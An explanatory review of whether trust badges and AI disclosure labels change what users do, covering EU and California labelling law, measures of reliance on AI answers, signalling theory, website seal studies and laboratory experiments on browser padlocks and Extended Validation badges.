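# Do trust badges and disclosure labels for AI systems change what users do?

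## Kinds of label and badge, and how their effect is measured

A trust badge or disclosure label is a short sign that a company, platform or regulator puts next to a product, website or piece of content to tell people something they could not easily check themselves. For AI, the sign may be the words "AI-generated" under a video, a notice in a chat window that the user is talking to a machine, an auditor's seal, or a highlight on the doubtful words in an answer. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California now require some of these signs, and companies add others voluntarily. Both hope that people who see the signs will act differently, for example by checking a claim, doubting a voice or reconsidering an answer.

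Browser makers had the same hope for more than twenty years. They put padlocks and identity badges beside web addresses, researchers tested whether anyone used them, and the makers eventually removed most of them. Browser badges have been studied for longer than AI labels, and some of the evidence comes from people's ordinary browsing, so it is a useful comparison for the newer work. Comparing the two requires names for the kinds of sign and care about what counts as an effect.

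### The signals

A *security indicator* is a sign in the browser about a site's connection or identity. The padlock showed that traffic between the browser and the site was encrypted. It did not show whether the site's owner was honest, since fraudsters can encrypt connections too. The Extended Validation (EV) badge also showed the owner's verified legal name beside the web address.

A *disclosure label* is a visible notice that someone made or altered content with AI, or that the user is talking to an AI. Labels on content are either process labels, which describe how the content was made ("AI-generated"), or harm labels, which describe what is wrong with it ("misleading"). The two are independent, since an AI-drawn diagram of the heart can be accurate and a genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites research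 on the trade-offs between process and harm labels, and studies in which users were confused about what AI labels mean. A reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" will doubt accurate content that carries the label.

A *certification seal* is a badge stating that a third party has checked an AI system against some standard. It applies to the system as a whole, or to how the company runs it, rather than to any single output. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. Audit reports are written for specialists, so an ordinary user might instead see the result as a seal.

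A *provenance mark* is a visible sign of where a piece of media came from and how it was edited. It is based on either signed metadata or a watermark. Signed metadata is a record in the file with a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect but people usually can't. A file can have valid metadata and still show viewers no mark if the app displaying it doesn't turn the metadata into one.

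An *answer-level cue* concerns one particular AI answer. It may be a statement of uncertainty, a link to a source, or a highlight on doubtful words. Unlike a seal or a chatbot notice, it can change from one answer to the next.

Any of these can be a *passive indicator* or an *active warning*. A passive indicator sits in the interface, where the user can ignore it. An active warning interrupts the user and requires a choice before they can continue, like the full-page message a browser shows before a dangerous site. The same wording can be used for both. For example, "This answer may be wrong" is a passive indicator in grey type under a chat box, but an active warning in a dialogue that the user has to dismiss.

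### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

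The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. It gave no grace period for chatbot notices or deepfake labels.

The Act distinguishes hidden marks from visible labels. A provider's watermark does not satisfy the deployer's duty to label a deepfake, because people must be able to perceive the label without special tools, at the latest when they first encounter the content. Under the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, hidden marks in most media should have two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Platforms do not always preserve these marks or act on them after upload. The deployer's duty also excludes purely personal use, which exempts much of what individuals post on social media.

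The Commission published three icons along with the Code on 10 June 2026 (Heuking, 2026). Some summaries give the date as 20 July, which is when the Commission issued its guidelines. According to PayTechLaw's *AI Act*, a basic icon covers any AI involvement, a second marks content generated entirely by AI, and a third marks human-made content partly modified with AI, such as an AI-altered photograph of a real empty flat. The icons are optional even where labelling is compulsory, so deployers may use another label, as CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* notes, and in user testing people recognised the icons better with a text label.

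China's labelling rules date from September 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues list China, the EU and California among the major jurisdictions where the law now requires AI content to be marked and disclosed.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) distinguishes a "manifest" disclosure, which people can see, from a "latent" one in the file. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that the version that became operative on 2 August 2026 required AI companies to include the latent disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the manifest one as an option, and provide a free public detection tool. The legislature had postponed the operative date from 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, removed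 the act's threshold of one million monthly users and rewrote much of the rest. According to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (the date in the title is a day early), from Senator Josh Becker's office, large platforms were to let users inspect provenance data from January 2027, and duties for cameras and other capture devices were to follow in 2028.

California also has statutes specific to chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can sustain something like a relationship with the user. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must issue a "clear and conspicuous notification" that it is not human. By default, the operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots,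 Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that a law Newsom signed on 28 September 2026 requires companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot.

All these labelling duties concern whether a machine made the content or is talking to the user. None covers whether a given answer is correct, and a passive indicator is enough to satisfy them. Their stated purpose, however, is to change behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* says the information is expected to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", which is a testable claim.

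### Five steps from sign to action

A signal must get through five steps to change what someone does in the way its designers intend. It must be *present* on the content or system it is meant for, and the user must have *noticed* it, *understood* what it means, *believed* it to be true, and *acted on* it.

Researchers use different methods at each step, which is where much of the confusion in the field starts. Auditors count how often platforms show a label on content that should have one. Eye-tracking or a recall question can show whether people noticed it. Comprehension questions test understanding, and ratings of credibility or trust measure belief. Only a record of behaviour (a click, a purchase, a password typed or withheld, an answer accepted) measures the last step, what people do.

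A label can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It can be on the screen without the user noticing it. A user can see a padlock and think it means the owner is honest, or understand a seal but suspect that the company bought it. Someone who has fully understood a warning may still go ahead because they have a deadline in ten minutes. These losses multiply. Suppose a label appears on 60% of the items that need it, half of viewers notice it, 70% of those understand it, 60% of those believe it and 30% of those act on it. Viewers would then act on a label in just under 4% of the cases that need one (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3).

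Survey experiments usually skip the first steps on this list. The experimenter labels every relevant item and places the label where participants will look, so the result tends to overstate the label's effect in a crowded feed. Researchers also can't safely infer the earlier steps from the last one. If people share a labelled video less, they may have understood the label, or they may have read "AI-generated" as "fake".

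### Scoring reliance

For AI systems that give answers or advice, the behaviour of interest is *reliance*, which means acting on the AI's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust affects reliance, though not linearly, and so do the wish to save time and the wish to avoid work. A person can distrust a chatbot and still paste in its answer, so even a well-designed questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance.

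*Overreliance* means following the AI when it is wrong. *Underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both. To measure this, an experiment needs both right and wrong AI answers, and the experimenter has to know which are which.

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this counts users as relying on the AI even when they would have given the same answer anyway. Some experimenters therefore ask users for an answer before showing them the AI's, then record how often they switch to it (the "switch fraction"). For numerical estimates, they use the "weight of advice", which is how far the user moves towards the AI's figure divided by the gap between that figure and the user's first guess. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 130 has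 a weight of advice of 0.3. All three measures work poorly for long conversations, since a user may accept one paragraph of an answer and ignore the next. For those, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measures such as how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft and how often users click through to sources.

Overreliance and underreliance have to be counted together. Suppose, for example, that an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions, and users follow 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one. Users therefore score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%, the same as if they had copied the AI every time.

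Suppose the company adds a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, and the share of answers users follow falls by ten percentage points, for right and wrong answers alike. It could instead add a cue that tends to appear on wrong answers.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Users' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| General warning | 80% | 50% | 74% |
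| Cue that separates right from wrong | 88% | 30% | 84.4% |

The general warning reduces overreliance but lowers the score by six points, because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones and users now reject more of them. An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would miss this drop and report a success. With this AI, a signal has to remove more than four points of overreliance for every point of underreliance it adds to raise the score. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is nineteen to one, so blanket caution lowers the score more as systems improve.

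The score counts every error equally, which is not always sensible. Per hundred questions, users who see the warning follow two fewer wrong answers but reject eight more right ones. That could be worthwhile if the wrong answers are drug doses, but it depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the score does not measure.

A chatbot notice of the kind Article 50 requires looks the same on every answer, so it gives users no information about which answers are wrong. It could still improve the score by prompting people to check, if they then reject far more wrong answers than right ones, but only an experiment can establish whether they do.

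### Effect sizes and null results

Studies of labels measure different things on different scales, so researchers often convert their results to *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around their group's average). If people rate a news post's credibility from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a label lowers the average by 0.3 points, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2 the two groups overlap almost entirely, and a random person from the higher group has a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. A small effect may still matter on a platform with a billion users. However, converting a change in ratings to d does not show how much users' behavior changed.

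Many of the studies of labels and badges report a null result, meaning no detectable difference. How informative a null result is depends on its confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If an experiment with 50 people in each group finds a d of zero, its 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.39, so the label might have no effect or an effect approaching medium size in either direction. With 1,600 people in each group, the same result has an interval of about −0.07 to 0.07, which is evidence that the label, as tested and on that outcome, has at most a very small average effect.

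A null result applies only to the outcome measured. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a warning leads users to follow 85% of its right answers instead of 90%, and 40% of its wrong answers instead of 60%. If the score counts right answers followed and wrong answers rejected, it is 80% both without the warning (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) and with it (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6). A very large experiment that recorded only the score would show a precise null, even though users had stopped following a third of the wrong answers they used to accept.

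## Theory of why a trust signal informs or fails

A padlock is evidence that a site is honest only if honest sites show it more often than fraudulent ones. The same is true of any badge or label. Bayes' rule gives how much seeing one should change someone's belief. People may respond more or less than that, but without the rule we can't tell whether ignoring a badge or label is a mistake.

### What a signal should do to belief

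The rule is Bayes' theorem written in odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean one bad site for every 99 good ones, or a 1% probability that a site is bad.

odds of bad after the signal = odds of bad before × P(signal if bad) / P(signal if good)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. The sign should reassure people if this ratio is below 1 and worry them if it is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the sign should not change their judgment, however official it looks.

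Suppose, for illustration, that 1 site in 100 is bad, and that 10% of bad sites and 60% of good sites have a padlock. A visitor who sees a padlock should multiply the 1/99 odds that the site is bad by 10/60, which gives 1/594, or a risk of about 0.17%. If nearly all sites, good and bad, had a padlock, the risk after seeing one would stay close to 1%.

| Bad sites with a lock | Good sites with a lock | Risk if there is a lock | Risk if there is no lock |
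|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0.17% | 2.2% |
| 97% | 98% | 0.99% | 1.5% |

In the second row the padlock leaves the risk almost where it started, so it has stopped being evidence about the site's owner.

The web has moved in this direction. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, found that phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, almost never used the certificates that produce a padlock. By early 2021, 83% did, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* reports that over 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows were also encrypted. That figure counts visits rather than sites, so it can't be used directly in the formula, but it suggests a ratio much closer to 1 than in 2009.

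A process label such as "AI-generated" can still be weak evidence that a post is false. If the label appears on 30% of false posts and 20% of true ones, it should raise the odds that a post is false by half.

The absence of a label is also informative. Suppose AI made 20% of the posts in a feed, and the platform labels 30% of those and mistakenly labels 1% of the human-made ones. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is then 15%, only slightly below the original 20%. If the platform labelled 95% of AI posts, it would be about 1.2%. It is therefore reasonable for people to believe unlabelled content somewhat more, which is called the implied authenticity effect. This becomes an error when they assume that a platform labels far more than it does. People who followed the formula would trust unlabelled posts more only as coverage improved.

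### Why the cost of a badge matters

Likelihood ratios change because site owners, sellers and creators choose whether to carry a sign. The standard account of that choice comes from Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when an employer can learn anything from a job applicant's education.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't change their productivity. An amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* in money and effort, and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises pay by 1, so the less productive workers won't get that much education if *y\** is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if *y\**/2 is less than 1. With a threshold between 1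 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

If education cost both groups *y*/2, both would reach any threshold below 2 and neither would reach one above it, so the employer couldn't use education to tell them apart. To be informative, a badge therefore has to cost bad companies more than good ones, which a high price alone doesn't achieve. A flat $50,000 fee for an AI seal is the same for a careful company and a careless one, and the careless one may gain more from the seal if it has no reputation of its own. An audit that a careless company can pass only by rebuilding its system comes closer to meeting Spence's condition.

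APWG found that 94.5% of the web certificates on phishing sites in early 2021 were of the weakest kind, which require only control of the web address and which providers often give away. Only 11 phishing sites had EV certificates, which require the owner to prove a legal identity, and all 11 were legitimate sites that attackers had hacked. This fits the theory, since proving a legal identity is harder for a fraudster than for a bank. But the count doesn't give the likelihood ratio, which also depends on how many honest sites bought EV certificates.

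*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) applies Spence's condition to "human-made" labels. The label works if the premium buyers pay for human work is more than certification costs a human producer, but less than false certification costs someone selling AI work. The paper predicts that the premium will grow as AI content becomes more abundant. If so, the cost of false certification must grow too, or the label will attract the sellers it is meant to exclude. AI can also make other signals easier to fake. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), low-quality senders can save more from AI help than high-quality ones who continue to work by hand, and under some conditions the two become indistinguishable.

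A disclosure label creates the opposite incentive, because it can hurt an honest creator. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that asks creators to declare their use of AI. Viewers value declared AI content less. The platform's detector misses some undeclared content, but creators it catches lose viewers' trust and pay a penalty. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a label costs a creator $20 in revenue and the platform catches one in four creators who conceal their use of AI. Concealing it is then more profitable if being caught costs less than $80.

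In the model, compulsory disclosure is the best policy for the platform only when AI content is fairly good but not excellent and saves creators a moderate amount of money. As AI improves, the best policy shifts from strict enforcement to partial screening, and eventually to no screening. These results assume that viewers discount labelled content, which experiments can test.

Weak enforcement could also make a label evidence that an AI video is harmless. Signalling theory predicts that self-declared labels will appear mostly on content whose makers have little to hide. If creators labelled half of harmless AI videos and 5% of deceptive ones, the odds that a labelled AI video was deceptive would be a tenth of the odds for AI videos overall, and a viewer who treated the label as a warning would draw the wrong conclusion.

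### Website seals and adverse selection

In insurance, *adverse selection* means that the people most eager to buy a policy are often the worst risks. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for the same problem in the seals that websites displayed to reassure customers. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year for its privacy seal and relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves.

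Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, and checked them for bad behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
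|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. By the odds formula, the seal should have made a well-informed visitor more suspicious. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, a check that matters because complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test.

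BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants in more detail, did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were later rated untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the popular sites.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that their behavior had not changed.

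Edelman's explanation is mostly about money. Certifiers earned a fee for each site they approved and nothing for those they refused. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study in a blog post. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe replied that, of the four bad members Edelman had named, two had left the programme, one had never been certified and was listed because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new scheme.

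The reply corrects at least one of Edelman's examples but doesn't explain the gap between sites with and without seals. Rejecting 12% of applicants wouldn't close that gap if the applicants were much worse than average to begin with. If SiteAdvisor's ratings were too harsh, they would have been harsh on sites without seals too. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things, since a site could flood its users with email and still comply with TRUSTe's privacy rules. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answers that most users would side with SiteAdvisor in such a case, and discloses a seat on that company's advisory board. If users did read a privacy seal as a general endorsement, they could easily read an AI seal for good record-keeping as a promise of correct answers.

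Fully informed users would learn to ignore a worthless seal, and companies would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that such seals survive because some users learn slowly or never. Persuasion research offers a reason why users might not learn. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people can process an AI certificate. They can think through what it covers or take it as a quick cue, in which case they may trust a bad seal as much as a good one. According to signalling theory, whether an AI seal *should* change reliance depends on how strict the certifier is, but if users treat the seal as a quick cue, a lax one could change reliance just as much.

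### Missing signs and repeated signs

In the odds formula, a missing padlock is evidence like any other, but people have difficulty using that evidence. They have to know which pages should have a padlock and remember to look for it each time, with nothing on the screen to prompt them. Even a diligent user in 2009 had no simple rule to follow. As Herley points out, some sites encrypted only the step that sent the password, so a sound login page might show no padlock.

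A sign that marks the bad case requires much less of the user than one that marks the good case, because the user doesn't have to notice that a sign is missing. In *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, Schechter (2016) wrote that users do not perceive a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and announced that from January 2017 Google's Chrome browser would instead label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers.

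Schechter added that users become blind to warnings they see too often. This is habituation, which Cranor defines in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* as the tendency for a stimulus to have less impact as people get used to it. Brain-imaging studies have also found weaker responses to repeated security warnings. People can become habituated to accurate labels as well as inaccurate ones. Cranor also warns that frequent alerts about small risks may teach users to ignore similar-looking alerts about serious ones.

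Users who remember false alarms may not believe the next warning even if they notice it. Changing a warning's appearance might restore attention to it, but only better accuracy would give users a reason to believe it.

These points favour marking whichever case is rarer. When most of the web was unencrypted, a "not secure" label would have been on most pages, and users would soon have stopped noticing it. AI labels could start out rare and become common. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day sees 4 labels if 2% of posts carry one, and 120 if 60% do. If users habituate, the label will have less effect as AI content spreads, and a ten-minute experiment will find a larger effect than a platform gets after a year. Almost nobody should be alerted by a missing label on a deepfake.

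### When ignoring a warning is rational

Security specialists often describe users who ignore advice as lazy or ignorant. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that these users are making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in time, every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If following the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm costs H, the advice is worth following only if

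cost of following it < Δp × H

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that prevented every case would be worth following only if it took less than one second a day.

Herley applies this to the advice that people should read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. An estimated 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average loss across all users was 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Herley valued the time of 180 million American internet users at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, reading addresses would cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for clearing up after phishing.

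Certificate warnings are a more extreme case. Browsers showed them when something was wrong with a site's certificate, typically because an honest site had let it expire. Phishing sites avoided the warnings by using no certificate at all. Herley concluded that nearly every warning users saw was a false alarm, and found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm.

That conclusion leaves out deterrence. Herley observes that attackers went without certificates rather than risk triggering the warning. If they avoided other attacks for the same reason, the warnings protected people even though every warning users saw was a false alarm. Herley accepts that certificates are still necessary and that most security advice has some benefit. The phishing calculation also assumes a minute a day and ten hours of cleanup, and its average doesn't show that some victims lose their savings. Still,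 these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning appears on 90% of dangerous pages and 5% of safe ones. The warning is strong evidence, because it is 18 times as likely to appear on a dangerous page as on a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 18). Yet only about 1.8% of pages with a warning are dangerous. Whether to stop depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a user might reasonably stop at a bank login and carry on to a recipe.

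The same reasoning applies to a notice that an AI can make mistakes. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, and checking takes 2 minutes and catches every error. Checking every answer would save an average of 1 minute per answer but take 2, so the user should ignore the notice. If a highlight marks answers that are wrong 40% of the time, checking one of those saves an average of 8 minutes and still takes only 2. Herley's argument therefore implies that general notices will do little in low-stakes use, and that cues on individual answers will do more if they are accurate. It also implies that users will check more when errors do more harm, for instance in a question about drug doses.

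### How people process a warning

The effort required is only one reason people don't act on a warning. Cranor gives designers a checklist of other reasons. The checklist applies the Communication-Human Information Processing model, which comes from research on product and safety warnings, to computer security.

In the framework, a person receives a message, processes it and then behaves in some way. Other things on the screen may distract the person, and an attacker or a technical fault may block or imitate the message. Processing involves noticing the message, paying attention to it for long enough, understanding it, learning what to do about it, and remembering and applying that later. The person's knowledge, beliefs, motivation and abilities affect the outcome throughout. People may skip or repeat steps, so the order is only approximate.

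This checklist includes the steps between a sign being present and a user acting on it, and adds two requirements. A user who understands a warning must also know what to do next and be able to do it. The right-hand column below applies the checklist to AI labels.

| Component | Cranor's question | Possible failure with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Does anything stop the message from arriving as intended? | An uploader removes the provenance data |
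| Attention | Do users notice it and read it? | The label sits in small grey type under a moving video |
| Comprehension | Do they know what it means? | They take "AI-generated" to mean "false" |
| Knowledge acquisition | Do they know what to do? | The label names no action |
| Beliefs and motivation | Do they believe it and care? | They want the answer quickly |
| Capability | Can they do it? | They can't judge a legal citation |

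Cranor's example, based on a user study of browser phishing warnings, shows why measuring behaviour alone can mislead a researcher. Some participants thought that the email that led them to the site was genuine and that the site had a temporary fault. They kept clicking the link, and the browser blocked them each time. They stayed safe without understanding the warning, and a researcher who recorded only whether they reached the site would have counted the warning as a complete success.

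The framework predicts where effects should differ but not how large they will be, because Cranor deliberately left the relations between its parts vague. Active warnings should change behaviour more than passive indicators, because users can't miss them. Labels that name a specific, feasible action should change behaviour more than labels that only describe the content. The label "AI-generated" names no action, so it may well change what people believe about a post without changing whether they share it.

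Cranor also recommends asking whether software could handle the danger without involving the user before designing any warning. A browser that blocks a known phishing site outright protects users whether or not they would notice, understand or believe a warning. But users can't get past a mistaken block, so blocking works best when the detector makes few mistakes and the harm is serious.

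## Laboratory and survey studies of browser security indicators

In the mid-2000s, as phishing spread, researchers began showing people fake websites to find out whether browser security indicators helped them. Most of these experiments had between 20 and 70 participants, far fewer than later studies of live browsing. But the researchers could watch participants decide and then ask for their reasons, which browser logs don't record.

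### Telling real sites from fakes

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university students and staff to examine 20 websites and say which were fraudulent. Seven sites were real, 12 were fake, and one was included to trigger a certificate warning and didn't count towards the score. Participants knew that any site might be fake, and they explained their reasoning aloud.

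On average, the 22 participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly, or 61%, when guessing would have given 9.5. Five of them looked only at the page itself, such as its logo, its layout and whether its links worked, and they had the five lowest scores (6, 7, 7, 9 and 9). In the abstract, Dhamija and colleagues link these five to an error rate of 40%, but that is the rate for all 22 participants, and the five were wrong 60% of the time. They would have scored 7 by accepting every site as real, so checking the page barely helped them.

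Only seven of the 22 participants took the browser's padlock into account. Some who noticed it gave more weight to a picture of a padlock inside the page, where any fraudster can put one.

The most successful fake, which fooled 20 of the 22 participants, was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at an address that spelled "west" with two v's. Many liked its animated bear, and one reasoned that the video would have taken a lot of effort to copy. Six clicked a security company's seal on the page, which opened that company's genuine confirmation of the real bank's certificate, a page any site could link to. The 20 included a customer of the bank who had expert security knowledge and normally checked all the browser's security indicators. Seventeen of the 22 rejected a real, encrypted page from the broker E*Trade, which had a plain design and an unfamiliar address.

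When the certificate warning appeared at the end, 15 participants clicked "OK" without reading it. Only one person could explain his choice.

Dhamija and colleagues found no significant link between participants' scores and their age, education or hours of computer use. But with 22 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a weaker one.

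### Taking the signs away

People paying a bill are not usually looking for fake websites, so in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) gave 67 customers of one bank a task other than spotting fakes. They asked them to log in and look up minor facts, such as the date of an account's last statement. Software on the laptop changed what the participants saw while keeping the real connection to the bank encrypted. (The lead author, Stuart Schechter, is not the Schechter who announced Chrome's "not secure" label.)

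The first login was normal. At the second, the padlock and the "https" in the address were missing. At the third, the researchers also replaced the customer's personal picture with a notice about an upgrade, which contained a spelling mistake. Customers had chosen these pictures, and the bank displayed them above the password box so that people could tell its page from a copy. At the fourth login, a full-page warning copied from Internet Explorer 7 replaced the password page and advised people to close the site.

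Some participants used their own accounts. Others played a doctor using a test account, and half of them also read that the doctor worried about keeping the password safe. The table shows how many people entered the password at each step. The totals fall because the researchers excluded anyone whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

| | Own account | Role | Role, with mention of security |
|---|---|---|---|
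| No padlock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| No personal picture | 23 of 25 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 |

None of the 27 customers withheld a password when the padlock disappeared. Three people later mentioned the missing signs when discussing another clue, so ignorance doesn't fully explain this. The result is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about one in ten, so the experiment shows that few customers in this setting checked, but it can't show that no customers do.

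The full-page warning stopped 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts. That fits the prediction that active warnings change behaviour more than passive indicators, but the experiment can't isolate that difference. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so people who reached the warning had already encountered two others. Few had seen such a page before, because Internet Explorer 7 was not yet on general release.

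One participant was reassured to see the personal picture back on the page behind the warning, and ignored the warning even though it was a much stronger signal. Bank of America had encouraged this mistake by telling customers that if they recognised their picture they would "know for sure" that the site was genuine, although researchers had already shown that an attacker could capture and display the picture.

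### Badges that name the site's owner

Browser makers hoped that the Extended Validation badge would work better than the padlock. In Internet Explorer 7, the badge also turned the address bar green. In September 2006, Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested this design on 27 people (*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, 2007).

Participants first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites to get used to them. One group saw the green bar there without explanation, another saw it after reading part of the browser's help file, and a control group never saw it. Everyone then classified 12 pages as real or fake.

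The group that saw the badge without an explanation performed about as well as the control group. When the researchers asked what they had used to decide, nobody in that group named the colour of the address bar. Participants accepted pages with lookalike addresses 48% of the time and "picture-in-picture" fakes 63% of the time. The picture-in-picture pages contain an imitation of a whole browser window, including a padlock and an address bar, which a fraudster can also colour green.

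Marking the bad pages seemed to work better. Participants accepted 11% of lookalike pages that carried a yellow "suspicious page" warning, and nobody accepted a page that the browser had blocked. But the 11% and 48% figures come from different fake addresses, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

Reading the help file made people more likely to accept both real and fake pages. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers concluded that every fake page would trigger one, so they took pages without a warning to be genuine. This resembles the implied authenticity effect, but the evidence is thin. Each group had about nine people, and the significance levels were between 3% and 5%. With seven kinds of page and three pairs of groups to compare, chance alone would probably produce about one result that strong.

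Jackson and colleagues measured what people did with the badge but not whether they had seen it. *Exploring User Reactions to Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates* (Sobey, Biddle and colleagues, 2008) used an eye tracker to find out. Its 28 participants, aged 18 to 29, looked up prices in seven online shops and rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to pay there with their own credit card. The instructions didn't ask them to look for fakes.

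Some of the shops appeared in a test version of Firefox 3, in which users could click a small area beside the address to learn who owned the site. No participant noticed it. Others appeared in a version with the researchers' own design, a larger white button with one, two or three green lights. Fifteen people noticed this button, and eye tracking showed that they had looked at it for about 1.1 seconds at a time. One of them said, "I don't understand what it means". Only three people used the button to decide whether to buy, and nobody clicked it.

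A more prominent design got over half of the participants to notice the sign, but only about a tenth to act on it. The design also took up more of the screen, which is a drawback for browser makers. Even the participants who looked at the security signs spent only about a tenth of their time looking at the browser outside the web page.

Eleven participants looked at the padlock, "https" or the new button during every task. On average, they rated their willingness to buy at 3.4 without encryption, 5.5 with an ordinary certificate and 5.95 with an EV certificate. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The other 17 participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A minority therefore used browser signs, but the EV certificate, which takes site owners the most effort to get, added little or nothing to that group's willingness to buy.

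Jackson and colleagues thought the badge might work better once people had time to learn it. Neither laboratory study could test that, but Google, which makes Chrome, later ran a field experiment on a badge that had been in use for years.

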